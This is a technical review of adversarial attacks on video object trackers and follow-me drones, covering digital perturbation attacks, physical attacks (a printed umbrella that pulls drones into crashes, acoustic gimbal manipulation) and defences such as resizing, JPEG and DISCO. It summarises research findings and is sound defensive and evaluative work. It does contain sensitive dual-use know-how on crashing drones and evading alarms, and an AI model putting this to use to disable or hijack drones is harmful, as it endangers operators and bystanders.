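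Reusing earlier perturbations also meant that ε did not cap the total change. In the researchers' pseudocode for SPARK, ε limits each new update, but the attack then adds the sum of up to 30 earlier perturbations without a further limit. They checked one video with SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look, where 100% means identical. Even at ε = 2.55, seven attacked frames scored below 50%, compared with 14 at ε = 40.8. A change of at most 2.55 levels would be almost invisible, so the changes in those seven frames must have been much larger. The result is therefore weak evidence that tiny perturbations do as much harm as large ones.

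### TrackPGD: attacking the outline

The same research group soon built an attack for trackers without candidate boxes. Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *TrackPGD*, used the mask, the outline in which a tracker labels every pixel as target or background. Their attack raises

D = L(M, G) − L(M, 1 − G),

where M is the predicted mask, G is the mask from the previous frame, 1 − G is the same mask with target and background swapped, and L measures the error. As D rises, the prediction fits the old mask worse and the swapped mask better. RTAA does much the same with boxes.

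The error L comes from SegPGD, an older attack on networks that outline objects in still images. L weights pixels that are still correct differently from those that are already wrong, so the attack can concentrate on the pixels it has yet to flip. TrackPGD adds a weighting to stop the many background pixels from outweighing the few target pixels, and a term that reduces the overlap between M and G. The difference D strongly affects how well the attack works. On DAVIS2016, a collection of videos with outlined objects, MixFormerM's masks overlapped the true ones by 85.8% without an attack. The overlap fell to 52.9% when the attack used only the first part of D, and to 30.3% when it used both parts.

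On VOT2022, TrackPGD reduced MixFormerM's EAO for masks from 0.59 to 0.02, while the IoU attack left it at 0.36. For OSTrackSTS, a version of OSTrack that produces masks, EAO fell from 0.59 to 0.23.

These figures overstate the damage to the trackers themselves. Both systems use AlphaRefine to draw the mask, and TrackPGD altered only AlphaRefine's input image. The network that locates the target still received the clean image. As a result, OSTrackSTS still roughly located the target (its VOT robustness score fell only from 0.87 to 0.86) but drew poor masks (its accuracy score fell from 0.77 to 0.31).

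RTS is a better test because it uses the mask for tracking. It is not a transformer tracker, but RTAA and SPARK cannot be applied to it either. TrackPGD lowered RTS's average IoU on GOT-10k from 0.736 to 0.292 and its precision on UAV123 from 87.3% to 67.4%. TrackPGD reduced TransT-SEG's precision on UAV123 much more, from 85.9% to 20.5%, but SPARK and RTAA both reduced it to below 8%. TrackPGD is therefore useful mainly against trackers to which the older attacks cannot be applied, and it works only on trackers that output a mask.

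### Drone trackers that skip layers

Some recent drone trackers save computation by skipping parts of the network when they are not needed. In AVTrack, a small module called a gate computes a score for a block of layers. If the score is above a threshold, the block runs. Otherwise the features pass on unchanged:

f(x) = B(x) if g(x) > τ, and f(x) = x otherwise,

where x stands for the incoming features, B for the block, g for the gate's score and τ for the threshold.

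This creates a sudden jump. If the threshold is 0.5, a drop in the score from 0.501 to 0.499 switches off the whole block. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* that the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit at the threshold. The attacker still has to push the score across the threshold, and random noise rarely does so in a harmful way. It lowered AVTrack's precision on UAV123 only from 84.8% to 82.7%.

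The API attack trains a generator to flip the gates. Its main loss is the average of η · s over all gates, where s is a gate's score under attack, shifted so that a negative value means "skip". The factor η is +1 if the block ran on the clean frame and −1 if it did not, so lowering the loss pushes every gate towards the opposite of its clean-frame choice. Other loss terms distort the features, flatten the tracker's response map and keep the altered image close to the original. No colour value changes by more than 2.5% of the full range, or about six levels out of 255.

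| Attack on AVTrack | UAV123 precision |
|---|---|
| None | 84.8% |
| Ad2Attack | 78.5% |
| CSA | 74.0% |
| RTAA | 27.3% |
| API | 11.6% |

API is also fast enough for live video. On DTB70, another drone benchmark, AVTrack ran at 79.5 frames per second without an attack, 62.5 under API and 4.6 under RTAA.

Flipping the gates accounts for much of the damage, but not all. On DTB70, the full attack lowered AVTrack's precision from 84.3% to 16.1%. Without the gate-flipping loss, precision still fell to 52.7%. RTAA, a 2020 attack that ignores the gates, also did severe damage. CSA and Ad2Attack did much less, even though Liang and colleagues retrained the older attacks for AVTrack. Poor transfer therefore cannot explain all of CSA's poor results on newer trackers.

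Later gates were much easier to flip than early ones. API flipped fewer than 13% of the gate decisions in blocks 2 to 5, but about 89% from block 6 onward. Liang and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that grow as they pass through the network.

The number of blocks a tracker can skip also affects how vulnerable it is. The attack reduced SGLATrack's precision on UAV123 from 84.9% to 17.7%, but LGTrack's only from 83.9% to 48.2%. LGTrack can skip only three blocks, so the attack has fewer decisions to reverse. This looks like an advantage of its design, at least against an attack on the gates.

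### One altered frame against SAM 2

SAM 2 keeps the first frame in memory, so an attacker who corrupts that frame can affect tracking in the rest of the video without changing any later frame. Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*. Their attack, DistractAttack, steers the tracker towards distractors, which are other parts of the scene that it could confuse with the target.

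The attack runs two copies of the tracker, one on clean video and one on altered video, and collects possible distractors from three sources:

- regions whose features resemble the target's
- alternative masks that SAM 2 proposes but does not select
- regions outside the target that receive more of the network's attention as the attack progresses

The attack keeps a list of up to ten distractors that recur over time. It then adjusts the perturbation so that the mask disappears from the target and moves towards the distractors, and the target's features become more like theirs.

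Gebremedhin and colleagues tested the largest version of SAM 2.1 on 104 clips of 100 frames each. Their main score averages the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and also gives credit when the tracker correctly reports that the target is absent. The score was 0.836 without an attack. Altering only the first frame, by at most four levels out of 255, reduced it to 0.076. The tracker reported no target in 66% of the frames where the target was visible, and in another 9% it marked a place that did not overlap the target.

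The attack computed this perturbation using the next 20 frames, which would not be available to someone attacking live video. When it used only the first frame, the score still fell to 0.131.

One fixed pattern on every frame did less harm, with a score of 0.420, despite having twice the budget. With CSA on SiamRPN++, by contrast, altering only the template did the least harm. The attacks differ too much to compare directly, but a single corrupted frame is enough to defeat SAM 2.

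Older attacks differ widely in how much they lower SAM 2's score, depending on their design. CPA, an attack on the original SAM for still images, lowered the score only to 0.791 when it altered the first frame. VOSPGD, which was designed to corrupt a video network's memory, lowered it to 0.172. Testing with CPA alone could therefore have suggested that SAM 2 was highly robust.

Better memory management helped only a little. When perturbations computed on one SAM 2 tracker were applied to another, the second tracker scored between 0.076 and 0.192, even though some of these trackers have mechanisms for handling distractors. This test is easier for the attacker than most black-box tests because all the trackers shared the same public SAM 2.1 weights. Gebremedhin and colleagues also combined extra training on attacked images with a method that gives less weight to doubtful memories. When they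 recomputed the first-frame attack against this defence, the tracker scored 0.133.

### Following many objects at once

Multi-object trackers follow several objects at once, such as the people in a crowd, and try to keep track of which is which. Many recent ones give each object a query, a list of numbers that describes its appearance and motion, and pass it from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on two features of this design. The number of queries is limited, so the flooding attack creates convincing false objects that displace real ones. Each query also depends on its own past, so the memory attack makes an object's current query unlike its previous one and shrinks its numbers towards zero.

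Each perturbation changes the pixel values in one frame by up to eight levels out of 255, but the effect can last much longer. In one example, a flooding attack on frame 10 made the tracker MeMOTR drop every person in the scene, and it did not start tracking people again until frame 25.

Bouzidi and colleagues also tested three simple filters on the attacked frames: random colour changes, added noise and a slight blur. The table gives HOTA scores on MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos. HOTA runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well a tracker finds objects with how well it keeps their identities. The ranges show the spread of scores across the three filters. Daedalus is an older attack that fills an image with false detections.

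| Tracker | Clean | Daedalus | Flooding | Flooding, filtered | Memory attack | Memory attack, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 47.0–47.2 | 45.9 | 46.0–46.4 |
| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 52.8–53.2 | 46.8 | 52.6–53.4 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 62.9–63.4 | 41.6 | 57.0–57.1 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 55.0–56.2 | 48.0 | 50.4–51.0 |
| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 52.4–53.4 | 41.7 | 52.6–53.5 |

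The table only partly supports Bouzidi and colleagues' argument that older attacks are ineffective against these trackers. Daedalus matched the new attacks on MOTR and MOTRv2 and came within about a point on MeMOTR. The new attacks were clearly stronger on Samba. They also did much better against MeMOTR on MOT20, a dataset with denser crowds, where the memory attack lowered its score from 69.6 to 37.7 and Daedalus lowered it only to 62.5.

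The filters recovered most of what MeMOTR had lost to flooding but almost nothing for MOTR. Where they helped, all three gave nearly the same result, although they change images in different ways. This suggests that the perturbations depended on exact pixel values, so almost any disturbance weakened them. The researchers applied the filters to finished perturbations, and an attacker who knew about a filter could take it into account when creating them. They also give no scores for filtered clean video, so some of the remaining loss may come from the filters themselves.

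### Trackers with a second sensor

Some trackers combine ordinary video with a second sensor, which can help in poor light but also gives an attacker another input to alter. One such sensor is an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of full images. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attack both the video and the event data in *Adversarial Attack for RGB-Event based Visual Object Tracking*. They alter the video frames, insert false events around the target and use gradients to shift those events in space and time. The attack substantially reduced tracking accuracy on three datasets. Researchers have also attacked trackers that add a thermal camera.

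### How much of the robustness is real?

A tracker's score under a weak attack is only an upper limit on its score under a stronger one, and MixFormer and ROMTrack may score far below that limit. TransT lost 26% of its GOT-10k score to the IoU attack but 93% to RTAA, which uses its gradients. If the researchers had tested TransT only with the two attacks that can be applied to MixFormer and ROMTrack, it too would have looked fairly robust. MixFormer and ROMTrack might withstand a gradient attack better than TransT did, but neither the reproducibility study nor TrackPGD tested their tracking networks with one.

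Most of the apparent robustness in these studies therefore comes from a lack of suitable attacks. A smaller part seems to come from the trackers themselves. MixFormer kept more of its score than TransT under the same IoU attack, and LGTrack kept far more precision than AVTrack under API. But even LGTrack lost over 40% of its precision to an attack that mainly targets the few blocks the tracker can skip.

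## Can a tracking drone be attacked from the physical world?

Yes, researchers have lured commercial drones towards a printed umbrella and used sound to turn a drone's camera so that its tracker picked the wrong person. Both attacks worked in real flights, though less often than in the ground trials that produced the papers' headline figures.

The digital attacks described so far require access to the video feed or the tracking software. Someone standing in front of a drone usually has neither and can change only what the camera sees. A printed pattern is fixed before the drone arrives, so it can't be recomputed for every frame as a digital perturbation can, and it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, point out that digital attacks also alter areas nobody could physically change,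 such as the sky and the sun. A physical pattern can, however, be large and plainly visible, as long as it doesn't look suspicious.

### Posters and projectors

Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, gave the first known demonstration of a physical attack on a tracker. They attacked GOTURN, which predicts the target's bounding box directly from two image crops. With full access to its weights, they used a simulator to compute colourful textures, which they showed on a 50-inch television while a drone's camera tracked a person walking in front of it. The most effective textures contained a striped patch that drew the box off the person. If the person blocked the patch completely, the tracker could find them again, but it returned to the patch as soon as the person moved away.

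Other textures made the box grow. These worked poorly, because a larger box leads to a larger search region, which still contained the person.

With the drone stationary, the tracker locked firmly onto the screen in 57 of 80 runs (71%). When the tracker steered the drone, it did so in 6 of 18 (33%). The drone was already following the person, and its momentum often carried the camera far enough for the tracker to recover. Wiyatno and Xu also blame motion blur and reflections, which their simulator left out. Both rates are best-case figures, because the researchers had corrected the camera images for the room's lighting.

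Muller and colleagues replaced the screen with a projector, which can update the pattern as the scene changes. Their attack, AttrackZone, moves the tracker's box to a place the attacker chooses. It might move the box off the car ahead so that the road looks clear. In real-world trials with vehicles and a pedestrian, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average with patterns prepared in advance and 81% with patterns computed on the spot. These rates measure the effect on the tracker's box in video from the victim's camera, not on the behaviour of a vehicle steered by that box.

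A projector is poorly suited to attacking a drone in daylight. The projected image must be bright enough to show up in sunlight, and an open field has few surfaces to project onto.

### FlyTrap: a box that keeps shrinking

In *FlyTrap*, Xie and colleagues use an umbrella printed with a computed pattern. The person being followed opens it towards the drone, and the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern. The drone then flies closer to bring the box back to its original size.

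Suppose the person stands still 12 metres away, and the pattern halves the height of the box at every distance. The drone stops at 6 metres, where the halved box is as tall as the original one. In simplified form, the stopping distance is

d = r · d₀,

where d₀ is the starting distance and r is the height of the reported box divided by the height of the correct one. Xie and colleagues' version also allows for the difference in size between the umbrella and the person.

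With a constant r, the drone comes only partway. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a progressive version in which r falls as the drone approaches, so each approach causes another. If r is 0.5 when the drone is 12 metres away, the stopping distance is 6 metres. If r is 0.3 when the drone reaches 6 metres, the stopping distance falls to 3.6 metres and the drone flies on. If r has dropped to 0.2 when it reaches 3.6 metres, the stopping distance becomes 2.4 metres.

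FlyTrap makes the tracker misjudge the target's size, but the tracker still reports a box in roughly the right place, and the drone acts on it. The box's centre may even be accurate enough for a perfect precision score. If the tracker lost the target instead, the drone might stop or follow something else, and the operator could select the target again. FlyTrap also has to keep the tracker's confidence high, because drone controllers typically discard low-confidence boxes. An attack that shrinks the box but also lowers the target's score, as CSA does, might only make the drone stop.

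### What the 53.6% score means

Xie and colleagues first added their patterns digitally to recorded drone video. They computed a separate pattern for each of four trackers, with access to the weights. A frame counted as a success if the box met three conditions:

- its area was below a set fraction of the umbrella's area
- it lay entirely inside the umbrella
- its confidence was above a set level

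They then averaged the share of successful frames over fractions and confidence levels from 0.1 to 0.9. For comparison, they tested an umbrella showing a small photograph of the person.

| Tracker | Photograph | FlyTrap, basic | FlyTrap, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
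| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

The 53.6% average is therefore not the share of attacks that would pull a drone in. A pattern can shrink the box in every frame and still get a moderate score because it misses the strictest thresholds. Xie and colleagues argue that a score of 50% can mean the drone halves its distance. That looks optimistic, because the thresholds apply to area. A box with half the area has sides 71% as long, so if the umbrella looked as large as the person, the drone would stop at about 71% of its original distance.

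The photograph did slightly better on average than the basic pattern, so a small picture of a person explains part of the effect. But the photograph worked much less well in unfamiliar scenes, scoring 12.6% when both the person and the place were new, compared with 34.0% for the progressive pattern.

MixFormer was the most vulnerable of the four trackers. This supports the suspicion that it had looked robust to older attacks largely because none of them used its gradients.

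### Carried drones and flying drones

These scores are open-loop, meaning that the tracker's errors did not affect where the camera went next. In a closed-loop test, each box influences the next view. Xie and colleagues report a 100% success rate in closed-loop trials, but the drone was not flying. Someone carried it forward until the box returned to its original size. The attacker had the tracker's weights, and the trials used the same person and place as the training videos.

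Xie and colleagues started the trials from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. Two of their three goals were to bring the drone within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, and within 6 metres, where some attacks on a drone's sensors become possible. All the patterns met the first goal in every trial, and all but one met the second in every trial. Neither result is very informative, since some trials started within those distances.

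The third goal, a crash, required the drone to come within half a metre. The two progressive patterns achieved this in every trial and the four basic patterns never did, which is good evidence that the progressive design works as intended. However, a person walking with a drone doesn't reproduce a flying drone's speed, tilt or safety checks. In Wiyatno and Xu's experiments, the success rate fell by more than half when the drone flew itself.

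Xie and colleagues also tested three commercial drones in real flights, ten for each drone, without access to their tracking software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

A dash means the drone already started within that distance. The two drones that crashed are very light models that follow at close range, so the attack only had to pull them in over the last two metres. Xie and colleagues suspect these models lack some of the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's output. The samples are also small, so six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

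Only one of the printed umbrellas, the one with the basic pattern for MixFormer, fooled the commercial drones. The progressive version did very well in the carried trials but has not been shown to work in a real flight.

Weak transfer between trackers probably explains why the other umbrellas failed. In the digital tests, basic patterns made for one tracker averaged only 13.1% on the others, and progressive patterns 4.0%. The umbrella that worked had the pattern that transferred best, at 18.2%. It also looked somewhat like a standing person, so the drones may have tracked it as a smaller person. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, which rules out the umbrella itself as the cause. But without similar flights using a photograph, it's hard to tell how much the computed pattern added.

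People might not notice anything odd. When Xie and colleagues showed 200 people nine umbrellas, only ten picked FlyTrap's as the most suspicious.

### Can an alarm catch the attack?

A drone could raise an alarm when the tracker's box behaves implausibly. Xie and colleagues tried three such alarms from research on autonomous vehicles. PercepGuard checks whether the box has changed over the last ten frames as a pedestrian's would. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate object detector and follows the person's pose over time. For both, the researchers also made an adaptive version of FlyTrap, designed to avoid setting off the alarm. The table shows how often each alarm went off in the digital tests.

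| Alarm | Normal tracking | Plain umbrella | FlyTrap | Adaptive FlyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | Not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard was almost useless against an attacker who knew about it. VOGUES caught about half of the adaptive attacks, but it flagged a plain umbrella even more often, so an operator would learn little from its alarm. The original VOGUES may perform better, because Xie and colleagues had to rebuild one of its components and adapt it to single-object tracking.

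Avoiding the alarms did little to weaken the attack. The change in the open-loop score ranged from a 10.2-point drop to a 15.5-point rise, depending on the tracker and alarm.

The third alarm, VisionGuard, is meant to detect unusual movements of the drone itself. In a simulated flight, it missed FlyTrap at every setting, including those that caused false alarms during ordinary tracking. The test covered only one attacked flight and one normal flight, but the result makes sense because when FlyTrap pulls a drone in smoothly, the drone moves much as it would when following a person who is walking away.

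### Banshee: turning the camera with sound

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) attacks the camera's stabiliser without changing the scene's appearance. A drone's camera usually sits in a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a motion sensor to keep the picture steady. Certain sounds make the sensor register a rotation that isn't happening. The motors then turn the camera to compensate, and the whole picture shifts.

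Trackers are designed for targets that move only a little between frames. After a sudden shift, a second person may be closer to the target's predicted position than the target is. The tracker may then switch to the wrong person or lose both.

In simulations with five trackers and two gimbals, the attack caused a switch in 75.0% of trials and either a switch or a loss in 93.6%. DaSiamRPN, which is specially trained to ignore lookalikes, did no better than SORT, a simple tracker that relies on motion. On one gimbal, DaSiamRPN failed in 98.1% of trials and SORT in 94.4%. DaSiamRPN was much more likely to switch (92.6% against 59.3%), perhaps because it was good enough at recognising people to start tracking the second one. Without an attack, strong simulated wind caused switches in at most 17.6% of any tracker's trials.

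The physical trials had an overall success rate of 95.5%, counting both switches and losses. That figure is an average over eleven sets of trials. The drone flew in only one set and sat on a platform in the other ten.

In the flight trials, a commercial drone hovered at about five metres with the sound source attached to its gimbal. Its built-in tracker switched targets in 60% of trials and switched or lost the target in 80%. Li and colleagues also succeeded without touching the drone, but only on the platform, with a speaker about ten centimetres from the gimbal. They have not shown that the attack works on a flying drone from a distance. The conference's reviewers raised concerns about the close-range sound, the small number of targets and the controlled conditions.

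### Could rebuilding the frame help?

None of these four papers tested a defence that reconstructs frames. The nearest equivalent is a noise-removal method that Jia, Ma and colleagues published with RTAA. It uses the tracker's gradients to clean each frame in several steps. Muller and colleagues applied it to successful projector attacks, and the tracker remained hijacked. In another example, the method itself moved the box off the target when there was no attack. They give no success rates, so it's unclear how often either happens. The result is still discouraging, because projected noise resembles a digital perturbation much more than a printed umbrella does.

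Reconstruction defences are designed for faint noise, whereas the umbrella is part of the real scene. An accurate reconstruction would include its pattern, and a pattern that looks like a small person would still look like one. Reconstruction might blur the fine detail that the progressive version relies on at close range, although the attack worked in the carried trials with a camera that recorded only 640 by 480 pixels. Xie and colleagues didn't test simple image transformations, but they expect those to fail too, because they optimised the pattern to survive random changes in angle, colour and noise.

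Against Banshee, a reconstruction defence has nothing to remove. Every frame is a genuine picture from a camera that is pointing the wrong way.

Other countermeasures address the camera's movement more directly. In Li and colleagues' simulations, doubling the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second weakened Banshee because the camera turned less between frames, whereas a higher frame rate helped the attacker with SPARK. Limiting the gimbal's speed also weakened Banshee, but it can worsen normal tracking. UCMCTrack, a tracker that compensates for camera motion, still switched targets in more than 60% of trials. Li and colleagues also suggest soundproofing the sensor or comparing its readings with the motion visible in the video, but they tested neither.

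FlyTrap depends on the drone using box size to judge distance, so a separate distance measurement could expose the error. Wiyatno and Xu recommended in 2019 that commercial systems stop relying on vision alone and add signals such as GPS and motion sensors. In one example from Muller and colleagues, a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, still detected an object at its true position after the attack had moved the tracker's box. Neither paper tested such a safeguard on a follow-me drone.

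## How much do resizing, compression and general-purpose defences recover?

One of the simplest defences is to shrink each image and enlarge it again before the tracker processes it. Against the four attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on SiamRPN++, this recovers most of the lost precision on OTB100. Much more complex methods borrowed from image classification do slightly better at most, and some do worse.

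### Why losing detail can remove a perturbation

Take a row of eight pixels that all have a brightness of 100, and an attacker who may change each by up to 8 levels. Averaging neighbouring pairs shrinks the row to four pixels:

| | Pixel values | Averages of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Alternating change | 108, 92, 108, 92, 108, 92, 108, 92 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
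| Smooth change | 102, 104, 106, 108, 108, 106, 104, 102 | 103, 107, 107, 103 |

The alternating change disappears completely and can't be recovered by enlarging the row again, while the smooth change survives almost intact. A calculated perturbation often contains a lot of fine alternation, because the attacker chooses a direction for each pixel separately. Bouzidi and colleagues similarly describe blurring as a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes across an image and removes abrupt ones. Shrinking removes real detail too, so if the alternating row came from a striped shirt, the stripes would also disappear.

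An experiment on still images shows that averaging pixel values matters more than changing their position. In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) shifted attacked images by 1.5 pixels in each direction, so that each new pixel fell midway between four old ones. Blending the four values raised a classifier's accuracy from 0% under attack to 42.3%. Copying the nearest old pixel instead raised it to only 0.9%, because the perturbation moved with the image.

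JPEG compression discards detail by rounding. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step, usually with larger steps for finer patterns. With a step of 10, a pattern of strength 4 rounds to 0 and disappears, while one of strength 12 rounds to 10 and mostly survives. Rounding can also amplify a perturbation. Real detail of strength 14 rounds to 10, but if a perturbation adds 2, the total of 16 rounds to 20.

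Resizing removes fine detail, while JPEG mainly removes faint detail. Researchers have tried compression as a defence for almost a decade, according to *Keep It Real* (2025). Some have also redesigned JPEG's rounding for neural networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one such method, feature distillation, which chooses the rounding steps to filter out perturbations and then adjusts them to protect the features a classifier needs.

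### Resizing and JPEG on a tracker

Chen and colleagues tested ordinary resizing and JPEG compression on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The table shows percentage precision on OTB100 under each attack, and the last column is the mean of the other four. The resizing ratio is the width of the shrunken image divided by its original width. Without an attack or a defence, precision is 91.4%.

| Defence | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK | Mean |
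|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 | 56.4 |
| Resizing, 0.9 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 83.9 | 71.3 |
| Resizing, 0.7 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 78.4 |
| Resizing, 0.4 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 87.7 | 81.2 |
| Resizing, 0.2 | 80.3 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| Resizing, 0.1 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.4 |
| JPEG, quality 98 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 49.0 | 78.1 | 58.9 |
| JPEG, quality 94 | 50.1 | 76.5 | 51.8 | 83.6 | 65.5 |
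| JPEG, quality 90 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 | 72.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe resizing as having only a limited effect on RTAA, citing the rise in precision from 32.7% to 49.3% at the mildest setting. But they also report precision of 80.3% at a ratio of 0.2, although this shrinks a search region of 255 by 255 pixels to a width of only 51 pixels before it is enlarged again.

The best ratio depends on the attack: 0.9 for the IoU attack, 0.7 for SPARK, 0.6 for CSA (86.0%) and 0.2 for RTAA. If the attack isn't known in advance, 0.4 is the best compromise because it gives the highest mean. Choosing it from the test results makes the defence look slightly better than it is. Small differences in score also mean little, because OTB100 has only 100 videos and losing the target early in one more of them can lower the score by almost a full point.

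JPEG's results were still improving when the tests stopped at quality 90, which is mild compression. Results from robotics suggest that stronger compression might do more. *DRIFT* (2026) tested JPEG against an adversarial patch, a visible pattern placed in the scene to disrupt robot-control models. At quality 75 and above, the attack succeeded in 75 to 100% of trials on two of four groups of tasks. At quality 50 to 60 or below, it succeeded in at most 12% of trials on three of the groups. On the fourth, which has longer tasks, the attack's success rate never fell below 16%, even at quality 10. A tracker may respond differently, and heavier compression would remove more of the target's detail.

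### Why the attacks respond so differently

The gap between resizing and JPEG compression is largest under CSA, where resizing to 0.7 recovers 37.4 points and JPEG at quality 90 recovers 11.5. Under RTAA, JPEG recovers more than resizing, 33.4 points to 29.3. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their images of the perturbations show that CSA, SPARK and the IoU attack leave different textures.

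CSA probably behaves this way because its generator produces a fine but fairly strong pattern. Averaging cancels such a pattern, while mild rounding leaves much of it in place. RTAA weakens steadily as the image gets smaller, which suggests that part of its perturbation is coarser. Patches of neighbouring pixels whose values all shift in the same direction would survive slight shrinking and disappear only at a much lower resolution.

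SPARK is the easiest of the four attacks to disrupt. Even JPEG compression at quality 98, which hardly changes a picture, raises precision by 8.3 points. Chen and colleagues used the targeted version of SPARK, which tries to steer the tracker along a false path. This version must make one particular wrong position score highest, so a slight disturbance may disrupt it.

The undefended tracker loses only 15.5 points under the IoU attack, so there is less to recover. The attack also builds its perturbation from random noise, which contains both coarse and fine patterns, and resizing removes only the fine ones. When the image is shrunk to 0.3 of its size, the loss of real detail outweighs the benefit, and precision falls to 74.9%, lower than with no defence.

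The tracker's feedback loop probably amplifies all these differences, because each predicted box determines where the next frame is cropped. A defence that weakens each frame's perturbation just enough to keep the box near the target also keeps the next crop near the target, even if some of the perturbation remains. If the defence is slightly too weak, the errors accumulate from frame to frame.

The 80.3% that resizing to 0.2 gives under RTAA may therefore not hold at the attack's full strength. In the 2024 study by Jia and colleagues, the full-strength attack left the undefended tracker with 3.3% precision. A Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its surroundings, raised precision to only 42.3%, and random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue raised it to 25.2%.

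### Adversarial fine-tuning

Instead of cleaning the image, a developer can retrain the tracker on attacked images. In its standard form, this adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ; θ) ],

where x is a training image, δ a perturbation within the budget and L the training loss. The inner step finds a damaging perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. Fine-tuning starts from a tracker that already works and mixes attacked images with clean ones.

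Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of SiamRPN++. The first was trained on perturbations from the one-step attack FGSM, the second on those from PGD, which takes repeated steps much as BIM does, and the third on those from CSA. The table again uses precision on OTB100, here to compare these versions with two defences from image classification.

| Defence | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK | Mean |
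|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned on FGSM | 53.5 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 69.6 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuned on PGD | 50.2 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 62.6 |
| Fine-tuned on CSA | 52.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 65.1 | 68.9 |
| DISCO | 86.3 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 83.6 |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 | – | – |

Training on CSA works well against CSA, but much of the benefit does not transfer to other attacks. Against SPARK, none of the three versions does better than the original tracker, and two do clearly worse. On UAV123, training on CSA raises precision under CSA from 46.5% to 74.2% but lowers it under SPARK from 40.8% to 34.5%.

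The comparison may put fine-tuning at a disadvantage to the other defences. RTAA and SPARK compute gradients from the tracker's weights. If Chen and colleagues gave these attacks the retrained weights, as their description of the set-up implies, the attacks adapted to the defence. But if the defence is a filter that cleans the image, their gradients don't account for it. CSA uses a generator trained in advance, so it doesn't adapt in either case. This may be another reason why fine-tuning did best against it.

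Jia and colleagues also tried adversarial training against RTAA at full strength. Precision rose from 3.3% to 31.8%, less than with a simple blur.

### DISCO: predicting each pixel from its surroundings

In *DISCO*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2022) start from the idea that a perturbation pushes an image slightly away from what natural images look like. Undoing this would normally require a model of whole natural images, which is hard to learn. But an invisible perturbation leaves the overall scene unchanged, so they argue that a model of small patches is enough.

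DISCO uses an encoder, a network of 15 blocks, to compute 64 features for every pixel of the attacked image. A small second network then predicts a clean colour at any requested position, including between pixels. Its inputs are the features in a neighbourhood of 3 by 3 pixels, the distance from the requested position to the nearest pixel centre, and the pixel size. This second network is a *local implicit function*, meaning that it represents colour as a continuous function of position in the image.

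Ho and Vasconcelos trained DISCO on 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. They made the attacked images with 100 steps of PGD and a budget of 8 levels. They trained the networks to reduce the absolute difference between each predicted colour and the clean one. DISCO has only 1.6 million parameters and doesn't need to be retrained for each classifier.

It does far better than JPEG on still images. The table shows the accuracy that Cao and colleagues measured under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes.

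| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Median filter | 42.5% | 17.6% |
| JPEG | 50.8% | 34.0% |
| DISCO | 85.6% | 68.3% |
| DiffPure | 87.5% | 68.0% |
| IRAD | 89.7% | 71.6% |

These figures apply to an attacker who ignores the defence, and DISCO is much weaker against one who takes it into account. Its protection also varies with the attack. On CIFAR-100, Ho and Vasconcelos measured 74.5% accuracy under PGD, the attack used in training, but 44.1% under MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps.

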